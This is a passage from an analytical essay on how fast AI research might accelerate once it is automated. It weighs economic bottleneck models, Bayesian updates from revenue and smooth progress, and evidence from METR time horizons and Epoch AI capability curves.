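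More chips wouldn't remove the limits on doing research in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual explosion still happens. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or becomes a one-off rise in the growth rate. This effect would be small at 20% automation and largest near full automation, when the number of AI researchers grows very quickly.

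Nathan Lambert takes a similar objection further in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that some researchers can usefully direct 30 or 40 AI agents a day, but hardly anybody could think of tasks for 300 or 400, and that AI managers will soon run into the same problem. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Trammell is more optimistic. He notes that AI researchers can share code, logs and experience without years of training, which could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. They can also become smarter instead of more numerous, he adds, and he still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

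### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production in which every task is essential, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Jones illustrates this kind of production with the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a single seal failed. With this elasticity, unlimited output of some tasks adds surprisingly little to total output. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and doing all of its tasks infinitely well would raise total output by less than 2%. Doing a third of all work infinitely well would raise it by less than 20%.

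Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar point about research. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

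How much weak links would slow AI research depends on what people do when AI takes over their tasks. The 2% and 20% figures assume that work on the remaining tasks doesn't change. In Davidson's 2023 model, people move to the remaining tasks, and tasks can replace one another more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of about two-thirds. The table applies both assumptions to research and gives the maximum speed-up if AI does unlimited work on the tasks it has automated.

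| Automation share | Elasticity 0.3, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.3, everybody moves | Davidson's 2023 assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti did not estimate a figure for AI research, so the middle columns only show what follows if their figure carries over. The columns differ little at 20% but enormously at 95%. Even in the third column, though, research can go 72 times as fast, which is not gradual. Weak links would keep AI research close to its present pace only if humans still had to do the last few tasks and the people freed from other work couldn't help with them. Research taste might be such a task, if only a few dozen people have enough of it.

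The same paper contains a growth model which suggests that steady trends may not reveal which outcome is coming. In the model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti compare three cases: AI eventually does every task, people always do 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The first leads to explosive growth and the second to stagnation. But if AI continues the historical pattern, they find the three paths "indistinguishable for the next 75 years", and growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075.

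Their argument is about how long an explosion takes to arrive. If machines throughout the economy improved as quickly as computers have, growth would pass 6% by 2030, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. In a fast scenario from Jones's work, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner and push growth to at least 30% by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI companies to this disagreement over bottlenecks.

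Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors agree that bottlenecks matter. One of their most striking results is that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, but it assumes an elasticity of 1, at which no task is a weak link. With weak links, AI labour becomes less valuable as it piles up on the same tasks, and growth trails off. Their reply is that AI can escape this if it takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's own history helps them. If American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the paper estimates, 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, because most of the gain came from using machines on more tasks. (To measure which tasks firms automated, the economists queried ChatGPT, a step they themselves describe as heroic.)

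Tadepalli also points out that a model in which enough labour can replace ability implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If they wouldn't, running more copies of the same AI won't remove the last bottlenecks, and the speed of takeoff depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks it can't yet do. Neither side has good evidence about this.

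### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. It took about 40 years to work out that small motors allowed a completely different kind of factory, with new layouts, training and labour laws. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's impact will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. They add that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should make anybody more or less sympathetic to their view. So by their own account, a smooth capability curve is not evidence for their thesis.

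Narayanan gave the latest statement of this view in a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He takes recursive self-improvement seriously, and thinks AI could soon improve itself a great deal on tasks with checkable results, such as making systems faster and cheaper. He doubts that this leads to superintelligence, because creativity is hard to check and many limits lie outside the lab. For example, a new medicine may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. He presents the normal technology framework as correct unless a discontinuity occurs, and says self-improvement could be one.

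The gradualist and compute-centric views could agree about what happens inside AI companies while AI does 20%, 50% and even 95% of the checkable research. Their predictions about the economy diverge earlier. In Davidson's 2023 simulations, world output was already growing unusually fast five years before full automation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would expect little change in output by then. Narayanan also expects people to keep deciding which research is worth doing. He says coding was only about a third of the work in software engineering, and that AI isn't shrinking the rest. If so, automating coding completely would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast.

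Compute-centric forecasters can accept nearly all of this. An AI company needs no regulator's approval and no new factory to use its own models for research, so the barriers that slow hospitals and law firms hardly affect the feedback loop. The economy might look ordinary throughout a software explosion. But these forecasters must dispute Narayanan's claim about judgement and creativity, which he calls a hypothesis that needs testing. His group is giving AI agents open-ended machine learning problems that researchers have solved but not yet published, and asking those researchers to judge the results. AI's mathematical achievements since his talk weaken his claim somewhat, though proofs are among the easiest research results to check.

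### Broad automation

Erdil and Barnett also expect companies to earn far more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research, because the United States spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They estimate that research and development has driven only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. And they think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important.

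Erdil and Barnett's view can be tested early. By the time AI does 20% of research, it should also be doing a noticeable amount of ordinary work. At 50%, disruption to that work should be widespread, and before AI reaches 95%, it should already have automated a large share of conventional jobs. The compute-centric forecast allows AI research to be automated first, so a company with nearly automated research in an economy with ordinary employment would be evidence against their view.

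Medical research is a poor guide to AI research, though. AI research involves no toxic materials or tissue samples, researchers do most of it on computers, and each company doing it has its own data to train on. The 20% figure also measures what research has been worth across the whole economy, so it doesn't limit how fast AI research can go once AI does it. A company may automate AI research because the result would be better AI for every other job.

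They aren't gradualists about the long run either. They expect AI to make the economy grow perhaps ten times faster than today, or more, mainly through broad automation. One of the two said on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that AI would eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything.

### Slow takeoff is still a takeoff

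Christiano expects AI research to feed on itself and growth to become explosive, but only after AI has had large economic effects. His view is not purely gradualist, although he calls it "slow takeoff." The four-year doubling of world output in his test requires average growth of about 19% a year, far above anything Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario reaches by 2075.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, longtime AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguishes fast and slow takeoffs by when physical technology changes. In a fast takeoff, software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and physical technology changes little until afterwards. In a "slow" takeoff, the feedback loop also requires AI to automate the physical work behind AI, such as making chips, so people would see changes in the physical world before AI could do all scientific work. The world would still become unrecognisable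 within years of AI automating science. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about extreme risks from AI expect no takeoff at all, and think automating science would speed up research modestly or merely stop it from slowing down.

The need for physical automation doesn't make an explosion less likely overall. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for the loop that improves chip technology and 80% for the loop that produces more chips. The loops with higher odds are slower because they require designing chips or building factories. Someone could therefore reject a software explosion and still expect an explosion a few years later.

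The terminology has confused this debate since 2018. Christiano's "slow" meant slow compared with Yudkowsky's sudden leap, and a gradualist would call the same forecast extremely fast. Someone who hears that the "slow takeoff" view is winning may wrongly conclude that no explosion is coming.

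## How far should years of smooth progress shift belief between the views?

People who think the evidence favors slow takeoff usually point out that AI has improved without sudden leaps and that its revenue has grown every year. In 2023 Christiano tried to calculate how far this kind of evidence should shift belief between the two views. He thought most people in AI safety agreed that economic growth would eventually become explosive, but disagreed about how much economic impact AI would have before then. He used AI revenue rather than world output because, on both views, AI has a large effect on world output only near the end, too late to be much use as evidence.

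### Christiano's calculation

On the slow-takeoff view, as Christiano described it, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so each smaller revenue milestone has a probability of about 1 of being passed first. On the fast-takeoff view, growth could become explosive while AI revenue is still very small. Christiano guessed that annual revenue before takeoff might then be anywhere from $10 million, which ten people in a basement could earn, to $10 trillion, just below the slow view's figure. He spread the fast view's probability evenly across these six orders of magnitude.

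He estimated that general-purpose deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. That is two orders of magnitude above the bottom of the range, so the fast view had given a probability of 1/3 to takeoff arriving before revenue got that far, and 2/3 to revenue getting there. The likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff is:

1 / (2/3) = 3/2

At $100 billion, revenue has passed four of the six orders of magnitude. Under the fast view, the chance of getting this far was 1/3, so the ratio is now 3. This already includes the earlier 3/2, so multiplying the two would count the same evidence twice.

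Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, and he was right. In *An update on AI's most important number*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025. The combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late August. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says it reached $100 billion in July. You and Bye also cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for all generative AI, which is arguably closer to what Christiano meant to measure and would raise the ratio to about 3.5.

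A factor of 3 should move an undecided person from 50% to 25% on fast takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's own probability as about a third, which would fall to about 14%. Someone who began at 90% would still be at 75%. Christiano complained that supporters of fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky in particular, had not conceded even this much.

He expected the objection that this kind of evidence could never favour fast takeoff, and he agreed that it couldn't. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. If the world still exists at time 1/2, the odds have shifted towards Alice by a factor of two. They keep shifting towards her for as long as nothing happens, but if the world ends before time 1, Bob was right.

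Revenue is a rough measure, as Christiano admitted. If one company sells AI services to another, the sale counts as revenue, but the same work inside a single company doesn't, so he thought spending might be a better guide. The result also depends on which systems are counted. Davidson noted in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that estimates of AI revenue in early 2023 were often $10 billion to $100 billion, 10 to 100 times Christiano's figure, because they included older and narrower systems. With those numbers, the same formula would have given a ratio of 2 to 3 straight away.

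### Does a theory that doesn't mention revenue lose anything?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, rejected the method. He expected a fast takeoff, meaning that the singularity would come less than two years after people widely knew how human-level general AI can work. But he didn't think large language models were an early form of that AI, so his theory made no prediction about their revenue, and he objected to Christiano inventing one.

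Byrnes compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The measured half-life doesn't count as evidence against the law, because the law doesn't imply that every value from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe is equally likely. A physicist would use other knowledge to predict the half-life. Byrnes said he would forecast AI revenue the same way, by looking at what current systems can do and how big the markets are.

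Christiano replied that a theory about takeoff speed can't be neutral about what happens before Byrnes's kind of AI exists. If ordinary AI systems transform the world first, takeoff will have been slow, whatever happens afterwards. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must believe that ordinary systems won't get that far, and must have some idea of where they will level off. Byrnes accepted this and suggested that they might have about as much impact as the internet or the printing press before leveling off.

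Christiano then asked how Byrnes's probability was spread over the possible revenue levels. He allowed that Byrnes might put all of it between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, so that the whole update would come when revenue crossed that range, but asked what principle would make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible. Byrnes answered that the early milestones had never been in doubt. Nobody sensible would have predicted that AI revenue would stop below $1 billion, he argued, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and tourists were already using a poor free translation website in the 1990s.

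I calculated the likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff under four ways of spreading the fast view's probability, each even on a log scale across the range at the top of its column.

| AI revenue a year | $10 million to $10 trillion (Christiano) | $10 million to $100 trillion | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
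| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |

Christiano offered the second column as a more generous version. The third reflects Byrnes's point about translation, and the fourth is the extreme case that Christiano allowed for. At today's revenue, the ratio is somewhere between 1 and 3, depending on what a believer in fast takeoff would have predicted beforehand. About 2 seems fair. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, another AI safety researcher also arrived at about 2 to 1, reasoning that gradual views had predicted massive investment in AI while the abrupt view had made almost no prediction about it.

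Christiano made a larger update on a different question, whether scaling up deep learning will soon transform the world. He thought the rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain if it will and at most 25% likely if it won't, a likelihood ratio of at least 4. His own probability had risen from 25% to 50%, which triples the odds. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what language models can do should change their mind, but he thought the revenue figure added no further evidence. Christiano's update raises the probability that transformative AI will come from current methods, but it doesn't address how quickly AI would then improve.

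### Where believers expected the jump

Some believers in fast takeoff say that smooth progress up to now was never in dispute. One of them wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that anyone who expected sudden change expected it when AI could do AI research and improve itself, but still found the smoothness so far "mildly surprising". Others in the discussion doubted that the two sides had agreed so closely. One thought that Yudkowsky and his allies had at least implicitly imagined less useful AI before the jump, because otherwise they and Christiano would have talked past each other less.

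In compute-centric models, a very steep rise can come from a series of small steps. Under the simple formula for the research speed-up, going from 99% to 99.9% automation multiplies the pace of research by ten. These models therefore don't need the threshold that another participant found hard to believe in, where AI goes from automating 99.99% of someone's work to automating all of it and everything suddenly takes off. If the abrupt-jump view predicts a sudden change only once AI does the research, it is hard to tell apart from a compute-centric forecast with a high r, and smooth progress before that point is not evidence against either.

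The 2024 commenter also offered to bet at 2 to 1 that world output would fail Christiano's four-year test for slow takeoff. AI systems were growing much faster than the economic value they produced, and the commenter expected the gap to widen as AI began to automate research. Christiano's test has produced no evidence so far. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected, and You and Bye calculate that AI revenue is about a thousandth of the world economy. AI can therefore earn far more than Christiano's version of fast takeoff predicted and still be too small, when research accelerates, for the takeoff to count as slow under his test.

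### Early revenue and compute-centric models

Davidson's compute-centric forecast is on the same side as Christiano's slow view in this calculation, because it also predicts large revenue from AI before AI could disempower humanity. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that AI would have less than $3 trillion a year of economic impact before that point, excluding its work on AI research. World output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so $3 trillion corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before that point.

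Revenue of $3 trillion would therefore count against the abrupt-jump view far more than the compute-centric one. Christiano's even spread gives that revenue about a 9% chance, compared with Davidson's 85%. The ratio is nearly 10 if we treat their endpoints as roughly the same.

Revenue that stayed below $3 trillion would be weaker evidence against Davidson than his 15% suggests. He called that figure especially uncertain and based it partly on his belief that human-level AI was unlikely before 2030, which gave revenue time to grow. Forecasters now expect shorter timelines. If generative AI earns $200 billion a year and that revenue triples every year, it will be about $1.5 trillion in mid-2028, which was Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding, and will reach $3 trillion in early 2029. Christiano thought the most realistic way to believe in a fast takeoff without making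 predictions about existing systems was to expect human-level AI so soon that earlier systems wouldn't have time to become important.

Recent revenue has grown faster than compute-centric forecasters expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario with a very fast takeoff, projected that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year then, according to Todd.

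This growth does little to separate compute-centric forecasters from gradualists. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025 and caused a temporary surge, as ChatGPT did in 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold that year but only tripled in 2024. Alternatively, they suggest, AI may be on course to automate much of the economy, in which case revenue could keep tripling. They also describe a feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more computing power, which makes better AI. This loop doesn't require AI to do AI research, so a gradualist who expects broad automation can accept it.

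### How much six smooth years are worth

Smooth progress is separate evidence from revenue, and an example shows how it affects each view. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose you think the abrupt-jump, compute-centric and gradualist views are equally likely. The chance of a year passing without a jump is 90% on the abrupt-jump view and 99% on the other two. Six years then pass without a jump.

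| View | Prior | Chance of six smooth years | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abrupt-jump | 33% | 0.90^6 = 0.53 | 22% |
| Compute-centric | 33% | 0.99^6 = 0.94 | 39% |
| Gradualist | 33% | 0.99^6 = 0.94 | 39% |

The abrupt-jump view loses a third of its probability, and the other two views share it equally. The abrupt-jump and compute-centric views both predict a very fast takeoff, so your probability of one only falls from 67% to 61%. More smooth years can't reduce it below 50%, which is where it would be if you ruled out the abrupt-jump view completely.

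How much smooth progress should change your belief in a fast takeoff depends on why you held it. Two people could both give fast takeoff a probability of 70%, the first with 60% on the abrupt-jump view and 10% on the compute-centric view, and the second with those figures reversed. After the same six years of smooth progress, the first should be at 59% and the second at 69%. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments should therefore be noticeably less confident now, while someone persuaded by Davidson's model has hardly any reason to change.

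The example also assumes that believers in abrupt jumps know how often to expect one. Suppose instead that they split their probability equally between two versions of their view. In one, 80% of years are smooth. In the other, which is like the one in the 2024 reply, 99% are smooth until AI can do AI research. Six smooth years then count against the view as a whole by a factor of about 1.6, but the next six count by only about 1.2, because most of the remaining probability is by then on the 99% version.

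One jump would shift belief much more than all the smooth years. With the original numbers, five smooth years and one jump have a probability of 0.059 on the abrupt-jump view and 0.0095 on each of the other views, so seeing them would raise the abrupt-jump view from 33% to 76%. The result depends heavily on the 1% chance of a jump in any year on the smoother views, which is the hardest of the made-up numbers to defend.

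It therefore matters whether any recent year contained a jump. The best candidate is mathematics in 2026. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September.

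Forecasters can be badly surprised by a steady trend, though. Davidson gave a probability of about 6% to a substantial discontinuity around the human range, which he defined as more than ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving at once. Todd attributes part of his error to misreading a curve that was steady on a log scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. The FrontierMath score had also already reached 40% at the end of 2025. I would call this a steep slope and not a jump, but someone who sees a jump should move a long way towards Yudkowsky's view.

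### What quiet years cost a compute-centric forecast

Quiet years can count against the compute-centric view if it gave some chance that acceleration would have started by then. Suppose a compute-centric forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to reach the point where research takes off in any of the next ten years, and three years pass with no acceleration. The forecaster gave this a 70% chance, whereas a gradualist gave it 100%. If you initially thought the two views were equally likely, the odds on the compute-centric view fall from 1 to 0.7, and its probability falls from 50% to 41%.

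If the forecaster's view is right, three years without acceleration also make it more likely in each remaining year. The chance of acceleration in the fourth year is now 1 in 7 instead of 1 in 10. Together, these effects raise your overall probability that research takes off in the coming year from 5% to nearly 6%, even though you have become less confident that it ever will.

Quiet years count much less against forecasters with longer timelines. If the same forecaster had spread the probability over forty years, three quiet years would only reduce the odds to 0.925. Davidson thought in 2023 that human-level AI was unlikely by 2030, so the years since then are only weak evidence against his view. *AI 2027* has a shorter timeline, and Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in that scenario. It hasn't failed yet, but a quiet 2028 and 2029 would count heavily against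 it.

The factor of 0.7 is right only for someone who can't see how much of the research AI is doing. Suppose the two views agree about when AI will automate research and disagree only about what happens next. If you can see that AI hasn't yet automated it, the quiet years don't change the odds, because that outcome had a probability of 0.7 under both views. If you can see that AI has automated it and research still hasn't accelerated, that counts strongly against the compute-centric view. The 0.7 is an average of these two cases. Watching the share of research that AI has automated is much more informative than counting the years without a rapid takeoff.

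A compute-centric model can be tested before full automation because it predicts how much faster AI research will go at each share of tasks automated. If AI did 40% of the tasks in AI research and research went no faster, the model would be wrong. Christiano's complaint that the fast takeoff view offers no testable predictions before the threshold therefore does not apply to such a model. Gradualists can accept the same early figures, however, so a successful prediction would support the model without counting against their view.

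## Can the shape of past capability curves settle it?

If AI already speeds up AI research a little, the curves that track AI ability should already bend upwards a little. A gradualist expects them to stay straight, or to bend only when somebody finds a better method. Several forecasters have looked for the bend in past data, hoping to learn which future to expect.

### Exponentials and hyperbolas

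An exponential curve grows at a constant rate. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, and its growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left until then. The growth rate rises by only about 11% over the next year when ten years are left, but doubles over the next year when two are left. The equation for fully automated research produces a hyperbola whenever r is above 1.

If T is the date of infinity, the hyperbola has the form:

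y = (1 − t/T)^(−k)

growth rate = k / (T − t)

The table compares an exponential that doubles every four months with a hyperbola that starts at the same growth rate and reaches infinity after ten years, so k is about 20.8.

| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbola | Hyperbola's doubling time (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
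| 2 | 64 | 104 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 512 | 1,660 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 33,000 | 1.8 million | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | infinite | 0 |

After two years the hyperbola has reached about 100, which is 60% higher than the exponential. But an observer would not know the true starting rate and could easily mistake the hyperbola for a slightly faster exponential, because one that doubled every 3.6 months would also have reached about 100.

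With noisy measurements, it takes about four years to tell these two curves apart. Suppose developers release six leading models a year, each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.4, and the exponential can take whatever level and growth rate fit best. The likelihood ratio in favour of the hyperbola is then typically 1.1 after two years of data, 2 after three, and about 50 after four. If the hyperbola reaches infinity in twenty years instead of ten, the ratio is less than 2 after four years and reaches 8 after five. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the errors are independent and that nothing else bends the curve.

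### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability curve comes from METR, where Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and colleagues proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half.

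The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knows the code would finish much sooner.

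The original paper found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024, and had reached about 50 minutes. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Estimates that use METR's larger 2026 task set and only recent models give a doubling time of three to four months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and 8-fold to 16-fold if it doubles every three to four months.

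This change is probably real. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. This uncertainty matters less for the shape of the curve, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged.

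A bigger problem with drawing conclusions from the curve's shape is that equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AI improved at a constant pace, its time horizon would grow quickly through the flat stretch and then more slowly. The leading models had left that stretch by early 2025, and the horizon has grown quickly since, so the flat stretch can't explain the recent pace.

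The measure also ran short of long tasks at the most interesting part of the curve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* compares this with a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and notes that there are few very long tasks and that estimates of how long they take humans are often guesses. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

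### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its method resembles the scoring of exams in which different pupils answer different questions. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

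GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored 137. Epoch AI finds that the top score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then took the top two places in November 2026. *The Acceleration*, a Globaia dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data, puts the top score at 174. A trend of 14 points a year from o1-mini would have reached about 167 by then, so the frontier was about half a year ahead. Scores change by a point or more when Epoch AI updates the index, and a single record could be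 luck.

The index measures benchmark performance, which is different from usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Whether progress looks like it is accelerating also depends on the scale. The time horizon multiplies every year, while the index adds points, even though both describe the same models. Taking the logarithm of the horizon would give a fairly straight line, and taking the exponential of the index would give a steep curve. No one knows which scale rises in proportion to what matters for AI research, and a bend on either one is informative only if equal steps on that scale represent equal gains.

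### Epoch's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most careful attempt so far to find a bend. It uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems.

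The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest growth to the fastest.

| Curve | What it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| Global linear | One constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line that may bend once, at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented linear | Slight, slowing acceleration |
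| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration at a rate the data choose |
| Exponential | Progress that keeps multiplying |
| Hyperbolic | Infinity at a finite date |

The time horizon is expressed as a logarithm, so a straight line already means that the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

Adding adjustable parts to a curve never worsens its best fit to past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. They chose in advance to compare errors over the six months after the fitted data. They also reran the test with single observations or blocks of data removed, and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5%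 of those reruns.

They also prepared the data in four ways, because the timing of releases can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. If companies release smaller improvements more often, a chart of record-breaking models has more recent points, which can look like faster progress. One version therefore filled in daily values between records. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

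Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best overall fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also forecast well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

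WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are easy to train for because a computer can check the answers automatically. AI research also includes much work that is harder to check.

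The finding doesn't contradict METR's original paper, in which an exponential fitted the time horizon from 2019 to March 2025 far better than a hyperbola did. Few reasoning models existed by then, and Epoch AI's best fit to the time horizon is also a pair of exponentials.

### What bent the curves?

A better method and a feedback loop can both make a capability curve steeper. Reasoning models gave companies something new to scale up: reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Gradualists and compute-centric forecasters can both accept that this made progress two or three times as fast. The speedup did not follow from either view, and such discoveries are about as likely under one as under the other. It is therefore little evidence for either, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

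The timing supports the view that a new method bent the curves in 2024. Under the simple formula for the research speed-up, AI would have to do half to two-thirds of the tasks in AI research to make that research two or three times as fast, and in 2024 it was doing far less than that. Compute-centric models therefore imply that AI's own contribution was too small to explain the bend, and a forecaster who counts the bend as early evidence of a feedback loop has misread the models.

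Part of the bend may also come from the measurements. Benchmark makers released many new tests of multi-step reasoning around 2024, and if those tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, the same improvement in ability produces a bigger gain in score. METR's task set has a similar break between the very short tasks at its easy end and the longer projects that make up the rest. So the agreement between the two curves is weaker confirmation than it seems.

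The trend after the acceleration is more informative. If the acceleration came from scaling up reinforcement learning, it should fade once this training takes up a large share of a company's computing power and can no longer grow quickly. For this reason, some forecasters expected the time horizon to return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The late-2026 index scores show no such slowdown, which counts against that forecast and slightly against the gradualists who relied on it. It doesn't count against gradualists who expect new methods to keep arriving.

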